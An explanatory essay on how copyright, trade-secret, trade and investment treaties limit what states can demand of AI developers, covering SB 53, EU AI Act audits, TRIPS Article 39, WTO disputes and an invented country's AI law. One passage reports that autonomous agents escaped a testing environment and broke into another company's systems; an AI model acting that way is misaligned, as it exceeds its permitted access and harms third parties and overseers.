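# How intellectual property and trade treaties limit what states can require of AI developers

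## What states ask of AI developers, and how a treaty can stand in the way

The European Union, California and others have passed laws that require AI developers to publish information about their models, let outsiders examine them, or account for the books, images and other material used to train them. Most countries also belong to treaties on copyright, trade secrets, trade or foreign investment, some of them much older than computing, in which they promised other countries to protect authors, companies and their secrets. A developer that dislikes a new AI law can therefore argue that it breaks a promise the country has already made. The argument is right only if the treaty's wording supports it, and its practical effect depends on who has the right to complain.

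### What there is to inspect

A small lender, for example, might want a computer to decide on loan applications. The training data are its records of 10,000 old loans, each showing the borrower's income and debts and whether the borrower repaid. A programmer writes the source code, fifty lines in a programming language that instruct the computer to read the records, guess the outcome of each loan and adjust two numbers slightly whenever the guess is wrong. The algorithm is this method of guessing and adjusting, which the programmer could also describe in plain English. The model weights are the two numbers left when the program finishes, say 0.8 for income and −1.5 for debts.

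The lender now scores each applicant by computing 0.8 × income − 1.5 × debts, in units of $10,000, and lends if the result is above zero. Someone with an income of $30,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 and gets the loan. With debts of $20,000, the score is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, and the lender refuses. A regulator who read all fifty lines of code would still not know how heavily the lender counts debt against an applicant, because that depends on the weights, which came from the records. The same code run on different records would produce different weights.

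A large language model has the same parts but billions of weights, and nobody can tell at a glance from those weights how it will behave. Treaty clauses that protect source code usually leave the term undefined, and Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, report that computer scientists have no settled definition either. They argue that a tribunal could reasonably interpret "source code" to include algorithms, training data and even application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside programs send a model questions and receive its answers.

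### What the laws demand

Transparency duties require a developer to record information and hand it over or publish it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a typical example. The law, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, giving its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.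 This makes the law hard to challenge under a treaty on trade secrets.

SB 53 also shows how modest such duties can be. In 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

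An audit goes further because a regulator or an independent body examines the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann et al., 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access covers part of the model's inner workings. White-box access covers all of them, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), and lets the auditor retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material such as source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

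Researchers disagree about how deep an audit has to go, and much of the treaty question depends on the answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that higher levels of assurance will probably require access to weights or activations, or the ability to modify the model, and concedes that such access could expose valuable intellectual property to leaks and theft. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer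 who passes off the model's answer to a different question as its answer to the one asked. For detecting lies by language models, access to the first hidden layer mattered most.

None of these simulated auditors read source code, so a treaty clause that covered only human-written code would not have restricted any of the three audits, though one that also covered model weights might have.

The European Union has taken the widest powers so far. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an official page on the EU's AI Act, sets out the power to evaluate general-purpose models and to request access to them through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this power applies when written information has proved insufficient or when a panel of scientists raises an alert, and that providers who refuse face fines.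 Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, the Commission may ask for source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at any level of access the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. By contrast, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, consisted of three researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

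Training data rules cover the works a developer copies to train a model. A consent rule forbids training on a work until the right holder agrees. A payment rule lets the developer train without consent but requires it to pay. An opt-out rule lets the developer use any work the right holder has not reserved, and a disclosure rule requires it to reveal what it used. Disclosure is also a transparency duty, and the other rules depend on it because a novelist who does not know that a developer copied her book cannot refuse consent or demand payment.

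### How a treaty limits a law

Treaties can limit AI laws by setting minimum standards or by prohibiting particular measures. Copyright treaties mostly set minimum standards. Each state must give authors certain rights and may give them more. A law that makes AI developers pay authors adds to this protection, while one that lets developers copy books without permission reduces it and may fall below the minimum. The source code clause in many recent trade agreements is a prohibition. It bars a state from requiring access to the source code of software owned by the other party's companies, unless an exception applies.

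Under the principle of national treatment, a state must treat foreigners from a treaty partner no worse than its own nationals. A rule requiring AI developers to pay only domestic novelists for training on their work could therefore breach a treaty, even though the treaty doesn't require payment for training. A testing rule that applied only to foreign models could also breach a treaty, if the treaty covers the service.

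Jones and colleagues find exceptions at three levels in trade agreements with source code clauses. Some apply to the whole treaty and excuse measures for aims such as public order or health, though Jones and colleagues think these leave regulators very little room. Others exclude a subject, usually government purchasing, from an entire chapter, so that a public hospital buying a diagnostic system can insist on seeing the code. The rest are in the source code clause itself and typically allow specified kinds of public body to carry out inspections or investigations, but they vary widely between treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires tribunals to give unclear terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. This is little help with the term "source code", because experts disagree about its ordinary meaning.

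A law that breaches a treaty usually stays in force. The law of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets each member decide whether its courts may apply WTO rules directly, and members rejected a Swiss proposal to make direct application a condition of membership, as Stoyanov recounts in *Enforcement of the Law of the World Trade Organization in the EU*. A US statute, available on GovInfo, the federal government's publications site, denies effect to any provision of the WTO agreements that is inconsistent with American law. Grimmett (2008), in *WTO Decisions and Their Effect in U.S. Law*, adds that private parties have no remedy under the agreements, and that an adverse ruling has no domestic effect until Congress or the executive acts. Disputes can therefore remain unresolved for decades. The EU won a WTO case against a section of the US Copyright Act in 2000, and in *EU Statements at the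 Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service (EEAS), it still says it wants to resolve the case "as soon as possible".

### Who can complain, and what they win

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO. The WTO's *A unique contribution* describes disputes there as "essentially about broken promises". Vidigal explains in *Remedies and Compliance* that a successful claim leads to a finding that the losing state must bring its measure into conformity, rather than to damages. If the losing state does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

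That last step has become easy to block. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* points out that remedies are available only after a case has run through the full appeals process, so a state that loses before a panel can avoid them by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. The WTO has not guaranteed access to a binding two-stage procedure since 11 December 2019, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). In February 2026 the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the body's seven vacancies, Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. It also appealed to that body against a panel ruling of 30 January. The ruling had gone against tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, as Naidu (2026) sets out in *Into the Void*.

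Nineteen WTO members agreed in April 2020 to arbitrate appeals among themselves. *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche, 2025) treats that arrangement as a stopgap that may last for years. The United States has not joined, so a complaint against an American AI law could be left unresolved on appeal, as could an American complaint against another country's law.

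The source code clauses are in bilateral and regional trade agreements, which have their own dispute panels. A state that wins before a panel can generally withdraw trade benefits from the loser. Jones and colleagues stress that the owner of the code cannot normally invoke the clause itself. A developer has to persuade its government to take up the case, and that government may have higher priorities in its dealings with the other state.

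Foreign investors are in a stronger position. Under investment agreements, a company can almost always take the host state to arbitration without asking its own government. *Investor‑state dispute settlement mechanisms* (Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard, 2026), a Banque de France bulletin, counts more than 2,600 such agreements in force in 2025. Between 1987 and 2023, the average award was $113 million against advanced economies and $285 million against emerging and developing ones, excluding one exceptional $40 billion award against Russia. Some tribunals base the sum on the profits the investor had hoped to make. Advanced economies won 53.8% of the cases against them and lost 30.3%, and the rest were settled. *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts the number of known treaty cases at 1,463 by the end of 2025, at least 56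 of them new that year.

Even a state that loses its case can keep its law and pay compensation instead. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, a tribunal cannot order a state to amend or repeal a law, as the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2020) notes.

### Regulatory chill

A treaty can also affect a law that nobody challenges. Regulatory chill occurs when a state weakens or abandons a rule for fear of a treaty claim, before any claim has been decided. Officials may drop an idea before anyone has made a threat, or they may retreat after a company gives notice that it may sue. Some scholars also use the term for states that retreat after a ruling.

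Regulatory chill is hard to prove because researchers have to show what a government would have done otherwise, and governments seldom publish the drafts they abandoned or the legal advice that led them to do so. When an investor has filed a claim, researchers can compare what states did before and after it. Iberrakene and colleagues cite two such studies of tobacco laws. One found that the claims Philip Morris brought against Uruguay in 2010 and Australia in 2011 made other countries slower to regulate. Where no one has filed a claim, researchers have only case studies and interviews.

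The best-known interviews come from Canada. For *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, Van Harten and Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials and mainly in Ontario. Ontario ministries were screening proposals for treaty risk well before they reached a politician. One former political adviser thought that the average minister would deny that treaties chill regulation, because he or she would never have seen a blocked proposal, while an honest government lawyer would admit it. Ontario banned the cosmetic use of pesticides in 2008 despite the risk of a treaty claim, because the public and the politicians wanted the ban.

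Van Harten and Scott conclude that investor arbitration leads to regulatory chill. Their interviews are good evidence that officials weigh treaty risk, but weaker evidence of how many rules they softened as a result. Other research on Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation found little consistent sign that officials weighed treaty risk or softened rules because of it. Some of Van Harten and Scott's interviewees also pointed out that an official who dislikes a proposal for other reasons may use a treaty as a convenient excuse.

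### An invented law

Suppose that a country called Norland belongs to the WTO and the main copyright treaties. It also has a trade agreement with a source code clause, and investment treaties with the home countries of the largest AI developers. Its parliament passes an AI law with three duties for any company that offers a general-purpose model to the public there:

- The company must publish a summary of its training data, naming the main collections and websites it drew on.
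- Before release, it must submit the model's weights to a state laboratory for safety testing. The laboratory's staff must keep them secret.
- It must pay authors whose works it used for training, at a rate that a public board sets.

The law treats foreign companies and authors the same as Norland's own. A company that breaches any of the three duties may not offer its model in Norland.

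## The treaty texts on copyright and trade secrets, from Berne in 1886 to TRIPS in 1994

Norland's payment duty concerns works that belong to novelists, photographers and publishers, while the weights Norland wants to test belong to the developer. Two treaties contain most of the relevant rules. The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works, which ten countries signed on 9 September 1886, protects authors. The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS) dates from 1994, and its current version from 2017. It incorporates most of Berne and adds protection for trade secrets. Neither treaty mentions AI, so anyone applying them to AI developers has to work from articles that negotiators wrote about pirate editions, photocopiers and disloyal employees.

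### Equal treatment for foreign authors, 1886

In the mid-nineteenth century, an author's copyright often did not apply abroad. Ginsburg recounts in *Berne-Forbidden Formalities and Mass Digitization* that some states refused to protect foreign works without a bilateral treaty, though an author might gain protection by publishing there first. In an English case of 1868, an American author had published in England while spending a few days in Canada. The stay counted as British residence, so the book received British protection.

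A writers' association formed in Paris in 1878 campaigned for a single copyright treaty, and the Swiss government called three conferences to negotiate one. The United States was unenthusiastic, according to *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986), a centenary volume from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that administers the convention. The US government replied that papermakers, typecasters, printers and bookbinders also had an interest in printed works, and it joined the convention only in 1989.

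Article 5(1) of the Berne Convention, as published by WIPO, gives a foreign author the rights a country grants its own nationals, plus the rights the convention guarantees. WIPO's 1978 commentary, the *Guide to the Berne Convention*, gives the example of a Senegalese author who first publishes a work in the Ivory Coast and finds it copied in France. French courts must treat the work as if a French author had published it in France.

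National laws can still differ under equal treatment. Some countries give artists a share of the price when a painting is resold. A foreign artist can claim that share in those countries if her own country has the same right, but no artist can claim it in a country without such a rule. A foreign novelist could claim Norland's payment for AI training because Norland's own novelists receive it. In a country with no such payment, she would have to rely on the rights the convention guarantees. Article 19, added at the Berlin conference of 1908, makes clear that these rights are minimum standards.

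### The ban on formalities, 1908

Even where a treaty protected foreign works, authors could easily lose their rights by missing a deadline or failing to file a form. An 1862 treaty between France and Prussia protected an author's right to control translations for five years, but only if the author reserved that right at the front of the book, published part of an authorised translation within a year and all of it within three, and registered both the original and the translation.

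Authors meeting in Brussels in 1858 had already asked for a simpler rule, under which an author who met the home country's formalities would be protected everywhere. The Berne texts of 1886 and 1896 adopted it, but authors found it hard to prove to a foreign court that they had complied at home. Some courts required a certificate from the home authority before an author could sue, which caused delays. The Berlin conference of 1908 therefore abolished formalities for foreign authors. Article 5(2) now provides that neither the "enjoyment" nor the "exercise" of their rights may depend on any formality.

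According to Ginsburg, "enjoyment" means the existence and scope of a right. A state therefore may not make copyright depend on registering a book, depositing a copy or paying a fee, and it may not withhold a particular right, such as control over translations, from authors who fail to file a notice. "Exercise" means enforcement. Without the word "exercise", a state could grant every author copyright automatically and then refuse to hear lawsuits from those who had not registered. Ginsburg concludes that special conditions on access to the courts, on injunctions or on actual damages breach the article if they apply only to copyright.

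A state may still charge copyright claimants the same court fees as everyone else, require them to prove that they wrote the work, and run a voluntary register. The WIPO guide adds that rules on how authors exploit their rights, such as model contracts, are not formalities either. So Norland could set up a register to help its payment board find authors, but it would probably breach the ban on formalities if unregistered foreign authors lost their right to be paid and had no other way to enforce their copyright.

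The Berlin delegates also adopted an early kind of opt-out, letting a newspaper reprint another newspaper's article unless the original expressly prohibited it. According to the WIPO volume, the French law professor Louis Renault wrote in the conference report that the ban on formalities did not cover this prohibition. A narrower version of the rule survives in Article 10bis(1), which allows states to let the press reuse articles on current economic, political or religious topics if nobody has reserved the rights. Ginsburg asks whether this rule could serve as a template for other opt-outs, a question that now arises for AI training.

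The ban has a large gap because Berne does not protect authors in the country where their work originates, usually the country of first publication, if they are nationals of that country. The United States, for example, still requires owners of American works, but not foreign ones, to register before they sue. In theory, a state could go much further and deny its own authors rights that it must give foreigners. Ginsburg doubts that this would last, because few governments can keep treating their own authors much worse than foreigners, and an author can publish online from another country first. Applying such a rule to AI would also require sorting the training data by country of origin.

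### The right to control copying and its exceptions, 1967

Berne had no general right to control copying until the Stockholm conference of 1967, although every member state already recognised the right in principle. According to the WIPO guide, the difficulty was wording the exceptions to cover all reasonable cases without making the right worthless.

Article 9(1) of the Berne Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction "in any manner or form". According to the guide, this includes every process "known or yet to be discovered", as long as the work is fixed in some material form. A developer that downloads a novel to a server for training has therefore made a copy, regardless of what the model later retains. Article 9(2) lets states permit copying without the author's consent, subject to what lawyers now call the three-step test. The exception must be confined to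 certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

The guide applies the conditions in order. Publishers normally exploit novels and schoolbooks by printing and selling them, so a state may not let others do the same, even if it makes them pay the copyright owner. If an exception meets that condition, the remaining question is how much harm it does. All copying does some harm, since even a single photocopy may lose a journal one sale, but the guide treats that loss as reasonable. It says a breach is likely when a large firm copies a monograph with a small print run and sends thousands of copies to its correspondents around the world. If the owner would lose serious profit, the law should provide compensation, for example through a compulsory licence, which lets anyone copy without permission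 for a fair price.

Payment can therefore remedy unreasonable prejudice but not a conflict with normal exploitation. Norland's law requires developers to pay a rate set by a public board. If the law also takes away an author's right to refuse, it creates a compulsory licence for copying and must pass the three-step test. Berne expressly lets states attach conditions of this kind to broadcasting, in Article 11bis(2), and to recordings of music, in Article 13(1). Both articles preserve the author's right to equitable remuneration. Article 9(2) has no such wording.

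The guide is a commentary by WIPO's secretariat and doesn't bind states. It says the wording produces "much difference of opinion". It was written with photocopiers and tape recorders in mind, which made copies for people to read or hear. The central dispute over training exceptions is what "normal exploitation" means when the copy is for a machine to learn from.

### The power to control circulation, 1886

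Article 17 of the Berne Convention preserves every government's right to permit, control or prohibit the circulation, presentation or exhibition of any work. It has hardly changed since 1886. Its purpose was to reassure governments that the treaty would not oblige them to let every book or play reach the public.

At Stockholm the delegates argued over how far the power extended. The WIPO guide reports that they generally agreed the article dealt mainly with censorship and public order. A government can use it to keep a work from the public, but not to circulate a work over the author's objection, except in cases such as the police publishing a photograph of a wanted criminal. The article also does not authorise compulsory licences. The delegates agreed unanimously, however, that states could act against the abuse of monopolies.

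Article 17 of the Berne Convention supports AI laws that restrict the circulation of models. Norland, for example, bars from its market any model whose developer breaches the law. If the developer objected that the ban interfered with its copyright in the software, Norland could answer that the article lets governments stop the circulation of works. Norland could not use the article to justify letting developers copy books without permission.

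### How TRIPS made Berne enforceable, 1994

Berne was weakly enforceable between states. Article 33 lets a country take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but it also lets any country opt out of the clause when it joins. Within each country, Berne provided for the seizure of infringing copies and left nearly every other remedy to national law. States could not easily revise the text because a revision needs a unanimous vote, and the last revision dates from 1971.

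TRIPS avoided this problem by bringing Berne's rules into the new trade system. Article 9.1 requires every WTO member to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of Berne and its appendix on developing countries, except for the moral rights in Article 6bis, which let authors claim authorship and object to distortions of their work. A WTO member that breaches Berne's ban on formalities, for example, now also breaches TRIPS, so another member can bring a WTO case over it. An appeal can stall the case because the Appellate Body is vacant, but no member could opt out of the procedure when it joined.

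TRIPS also requires members to make effective remedies available to right holders in members' courts, including remedies that deter further infringement. It repeats the duty of national treatment. Article 4 adds a most-favoured-nation rule, under which an advantage that a member grants to one country's nationals must, with some exceptions, go to the nationals of all other members. Norland could not, for instance, agree to pay British and Japanese authors for AI training on their works and leave out Brazilian authors.

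### Software, data and wider limits on exceptions

Article 10.1 of TRIPS requires members to protect computer programs as literary works, whether in source code or in object code, the machine-readable version. Article 9.2 excludes ideas, procedures, methods of operation and mathematical concepts as such from copyright. In the small lender's case, copyright therefore covers the programmer's fifty lines of code but not the method of guessing and adjusting that the code carries out. A rival who wrote new code for the same method would not infringe the copyright.

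The two weights are harder to classify because they are not code and TRIPS does not mention them. Article 10.2 protects compilations of data if the selection or arrangement of their contents amounts to an intellectual creation. The lender's program calculated 0.8 and −1.5, so it would be difficult to call them a creative arrangement, and the same applies to a model with billions of weights. A member may protect weights by copyright, but TRIPS probably doesn't require it to, so developers' claims over weights depend mainly on trade secrets.

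The compilation rule fits training data better. Someone who carefully selects 10,000 poems for a training set may have copyright in the selection. That copyright does not extend to the poems, whose authors keep their own rights. A developer can thus hold copyright in the collection while using other people's works.

The Berne Convention applies its three-step test to exceptions to the right of reproduction. Article 13 of TRIPS extends the test to exceptions to exclusive rights generally, such as the right to authorise translations or adaptations. It also replaces the author's legitimate interests with those of the "right holder", who may be a publisher or a software company. Members cannot use Article 13 to loosen their existing Berne obligations, because Article 2.2 keeps those obligations in place.

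### The public interest principle

Governments defending an AI law under TRIPS are likely to cite Article 8.1, which recognises that members may take the steps needed to protect health and nutrition, and to promote the public interest in sectors vital to their social, economic and technological development. A law on the safety of powerful AI models could fit that description.

However, the article also requires such measures to be "consistent with the provisions of this Agreement". If Norland's payment rule failed the three-step test in Article 13, Article 8.1 would not excuse it. This makes Article 8 much weaker than ordinary exceptions such as Article 27.2, which lets members refuse patents in order to protect life, health or the environment, and Article 73, which excuses certain security measures.

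A government can still cite Article 8 to support one plausible meaning of an unclear provision over another, because a treaty's purposes help to determine what its terms mean. Words such as "unreasonably" and "legitimate" leave room for judgement. A government can also cite Article 7, which describes the aim of intellectual property protection as a balance of rights and obligations that serves social and economic welfare.

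### Trade secrets before and after Article 39

The Paris Convention of 1883, the older treaty on industrial property, does not mention trade secrets. Its Article 10bis requires states to protect against unfair competition, which it defines as competition contrary to honest practices in industrial or commercial matters. Its examples are causing confusion with a competitor's business, making false statements that discredit a competitor, and misleading the public about goods.

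*Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) recounts that the TRIPS negotiators disagreed about whether Article 10bis of the Paris Convention already covered the theft of secrets. Continental European lawyers thought it did. In American law, unfair competition mostly meant passing off one's goods as another's, so the United States argued that Article 10bis did not require protection of trade secrets and wanted TRIPS to recognise them as property. The American proposal failed. Article 39 of TRIPS uses the term "undisclosed information" and presents its protection as part of the existing duty to prevent unfair competition.

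Article 39.2 sets three conditions for protecting information. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Model weights that a developer keeps on its own guarded servers would normally meet all three conditions in Article 39.2. Weights published for anyone to download fail the first, secrecy. A list of training data may still be secret even if every website on it is open to the public, because the article also covers information that is secret in "the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A developer could argue that rivals know each website but don't know which ones it chose or in what proportions it used them.

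The owner of information that meets the conditions must be able to prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Under a footnote, this includes at least practices such as breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing someone else to commit either. It also includes acquisition by third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in failing to know, that the secret was obtained this way. The rule therefore covers an engineer who sells a former employer's model weights, and a rival who buys them and is grossly negligent in failing to know where they came from. It does not cover a competitor who develops a similar model independently, because doing so is not dishonest.

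### Does Article 39 restrain the state itself?

Norland would take the weights by law, without the owner's consent and without breaking any contract. Whether Article 39 applies depends on how one reads its reference to honest commercial practices.

On the narrow reading, Article 39 only requires a state to give owners a remedy against people who obtain or use their secrets dishonestly. Kilic, following the intellectual property scholar Carlos Correa, bases this view on the article's wording and the failed American proposal. A regulator that demands information under a public law, for a public purpose, is not engaged in commerce, and its conduct does not resemble any of the practices in the footnote. The WTO's *Undisclosed information, unfair competition and anti-competitive practices* (2020), a chapter of its handbook on TRIPS, also links Article 39 with suppressing unfair competition, but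 this link comes from the text itself and does not settle what a state may do.

Other parts of TRIPS support the narrow reading. Article 39.1 distinguishes information under paragraph 2 from data submitted to governments under paragraph 3, which covers only medicines and farm chemicals. If paragraph 2 already restrained governments in general, much of paragraph 3 would be unnecessary. TRIPS also provides for compulsory disclosure elsewhere. Article 43 lets courts order a party to produce evidence, with protection for confidential information where appropriate, and Article 29 requires patent applicants to disclose their inventions.

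On the broad reading, Article 39 also stops a state from destroying a secret by ordering its disclosure. The owner must be able to prevent disclosure to "others", a word that is not limited to competitors. The footnote's list of dishonest practices is open-ended because it begins with "at least". A state's promise to protect secrets from thieves would also be worthless if the state could publish them itself. Finally, TRIPS contains express exceptions for copyright, trademarks and patents but no general exception for undisclosed information. On the narrow reading, however, regulators need no exception because the duty covers only dishonest commercial conduct.

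TRIPS treats undisclosed information as intellectual property, so Kilic goes too far in stating that Article 39 avoids doing so. Article 1.2 defines intellectual property, for the purposes of TRIPS, as all the categories covered by Sections 1 to 7 of Part II, and Section 7 covers undisclosed information. The general duties on national treatment and court remedies therefore apply to trade secrets too. But the definition does not turn trade secrets into property that an owner can defend against everyone, because the owner's right extends only as far as Article 39.2 provides.

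Fontanela, Costa and Marocco (2026), in *Harmonising Trade Secret Protection in AI*, come closer to the broad reading. They describe TRIPS and newer trade agreements as insurance against the "regulatory expropriation" of code, models and data, and they worry that strong protection of secrets can keep states from requiring explanations, documentation or access to models. But the outright prohibitions they cite are source code clauses in the newer agreements. They cite Article 39 for the three conditions and the duty to protect information that meets them, so their study is better evidence of what people fear from the article than of what it forbids. The study interprets legal texts and, as they acknowledge, offers no case-based evidence of regulatory outcomes.

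The narrow reading fits the words better, and the difference between the readings matters less for an audit than for publication. Norland's laboratory must keep the weights secret, so they remain undisclosed information after the handover. Even on the narrow reading, Norland would have to give the developer a remedy if a laboratory employee sold the weights to a rival, because that would be a breach of confidence. On the broad reading, Norland could still argue that a confidential safety test is not dishonest and does not reduce the weights' commercial value. A state could not use that argument to defend a law that made developers publish their weights, and would have to rely almost entirely on the narrow reading.

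Kilic is concerned that companies invoke trade secrets to resist requests for disclosure before any dispute reaches a tribunal. Others find these claims hard to contest because trade secret law lacks the defined limits and exceptions of copyright and patent law. She wants states to write public interest exceptions into their laws. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets already has some, including one for whistle-blowers. TRIPS leaves room for such exceptions on the narrow reading of Article 39.

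### Test data for medicines and farm chemicals

Article 39.3 does address governments directly. Many states require a medicine's maker to show that it is safe before it can be sold. The United States introduced such a rule in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Drug companies therefore give regulators large files of trial results, which their competitors would like to use and many health researchers would like to read.

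The paragraph applies when a state requires undisclosed test data before approving a pharmaceutical or agricultural chemical product that uses a new chemical entity, and producing the data took considerable effort. The state must then protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also protect them against disclosure, except "where necessary to protect the public" or where it has taken steps to guard the data against such use.

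Spina Alì (2017), in *TRIPS and disclosure of clinical information*, finds this wording "utterly bizarre" at first glance. A regulator may publish trial results once it has protected them against unfair commercial use, but the first duty already requires that protection, so the ban on disclosure appears to add nothing. One reading that gives the ban some effect is that it applies to a regulator that has not yet provided the protection. That regulator could publish only what was necessary to protect the public, such as evidence that a drug damages the heart.

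Article 39.3 does not apply to an AI model, because a model is not a medicine or a farm chemical. AI test results still resemble trial results in that they are costly to produce, they may reveal a danger to the public, and under a law like Norland's the developer has to satisfy the state before release. But the paragraph would matter only if, say, a drug company included AI results in its file for a new medicine.

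Both sides can still use Article 39.3 as an analogy. A developer could argue that an AI regulator, like a drug regulator, should keep competitors from exploiting the data it collects. The regulator could reply that even Article 39.3 assumes a state may demand secret data before approving a product, and that it allows the state to publish the data to protect the public. But if a tribunal adopted the broad reading of Article 39.2, the regulator could not simply borrow the exception for protecting the public, because that exception belongs to Article 39.3.

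### Why leniency is riskier than strictness

Berne and TRIPS protect right holders, who in disputes over training data are mostly authors and publishers. The treaties therefore limit how lenient a state can be towards AI developers. If Norland let developers copy any book for free, the exception would have to pass the three-step test. Norland could instead require developers to get every author's consent, because that would give authors at least the minimum protection, and Article 19 of Berne and Article 1.1 of TRIPS allow states to give more. Foreign authors' governments could challenge Norland's actual rule, which requires payment but gives authors no right to refuse, as too generous to developers.

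A developer usually owns the copyright in its source code, but copyright gives it little protection against inspection. The exclusive rights in Berne cover acts such as copying, translating and performing a work. A regulator who reads code on a screen at the developer's offices does none of these. If a state laboratory makes its own copies, the state may need an exception to the reproduction right. A confidential safety test has a good chance of passing the three-step test for such exceptions, because the laboratory doesn't compete with the developer or sell its software.

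The WIPO volume records that at the 1928 Rome conference on the Berne Convention, the Italian delegation proposed giving authors the right to decide whether their work is published. Had states adopted it, a software company could have used that right against a law requiring it to publish code. The article on moral rights that they did adopt covers only authorship and distortion, and TRIPS leaves that article out.

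The developer has a stronger argument under trade secret protection, which covers weights and training data as well as code. Norland's summary of training data helps authors discover who has copied their work, but Article 1.1 of TRIPS allows members to exceed the treaty's minimum protection only if doing so does not contravene its other provisions. If Article 39 restrained the state itself, Norland could not justify breaching the developer's rights by pointing to the benefit for authors. Whether the summary breached those rights would depend largely on its level of detail, since naming only the main collections reveals less of the developer's selection than a complete list with the proportions of each source.

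## What WTO rulings on intellectual property have decided, 2000 to 2025

Governments have argued over the meaning of parts of Berne and TRIPS in WTO disputes, though no dispute has been about AI. A ruling binds only the governments in the case, but later panels usually follow earlier reasoning. Lawyers challenging or defending an AI law would therefore start from five disputes, which concerned music in bars, generic medicines, censored works, cigarette packets and patents on phone technology.

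### Free music in American bars, 2000

Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act has two exemptions that let many businesses play the radio or television to customers without paying songwriters. The homestyle exemption, from 1976, covers a business that uses a single set of the kind people have at home. The business exemption, added in 1998, covers bars and restaurants smaller than 3,750 square feet and shops smaller than 2,000, whatever equipment they use. Larger ones qualify if they stay within equipment limits, such as a maximum of six loudspeakers.

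The EU, then called the European Communities at the WTO, complained in 1999 that both exemptions breached the Berne rules on public performance. The United States defended them under Article 13 of TRIPS. The panel's report, the WTO's *United States* (2000), is the only ruling that applies the copyright version of the three-step test in full. The panel held that an exception must pass every step and that the state relying on it must prove that it does.

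The first step confines exceptions to "certain special cases", which the panel took to mean that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow. The panel found the business exemption clearly defined, by floor area, but too broad. A 1999 study by the data firm Dun & Bradstreet found that it was open to 70% of eating places, 73% of drinking places and 45% of shops. The United States wanted to exclude businesses from these figures if they played no music or would stop playing it rather than pay. The panel refused because any of them could start playing the radio for free at any time. The homestyle exemption passed this step because only 16% of eating places, 13.5% of drinking places and 18% of shops were small enough to use it, and because since 1998 the only music it had covered was dramatic works such as operas and musicals.

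The Europeans also argued that the exemptions served no valid public purpose, while the United States pointed to the social value of small family businesses. The panel declined to judge the purpose of the exemptions. On its reading, a state does not have to show that an exception has a legitimate purpose, but a good purpose does not make a broad exception permissible. A government that exempted AI developers from copyright to speed up medical research would still have to show that the exemption was narrow.

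Under the second step, the panel held that an exception conflicts with "normal exploitation" of a right when the free uses it allows compete with the ways right holders normally earn money from that right, and deprive them of "significant or tangible commercial gains". Normal exploitation cannot mean every use the right covers, because then every exception would fail this step. The panel counted uses that already earn money and uses that are likely to become important. It assessed each right separately, so royalties from radio stations did not make up for royalties lost from bars.

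The United States replied that songwriters had never earned much from bars and restaurants. It estimated that collecting societies, which license music for songwriters, had licensed between 10.5% and 19% of restaurants, although about 74% played music. The panel answered that existing practice could not settle the matter, because otherwise a state could make a use free and then argue that authors had no reason to expect payment for it. The exemption also affected music it did not cover, because a bar owner who paid to play CDs could switch to the radio.

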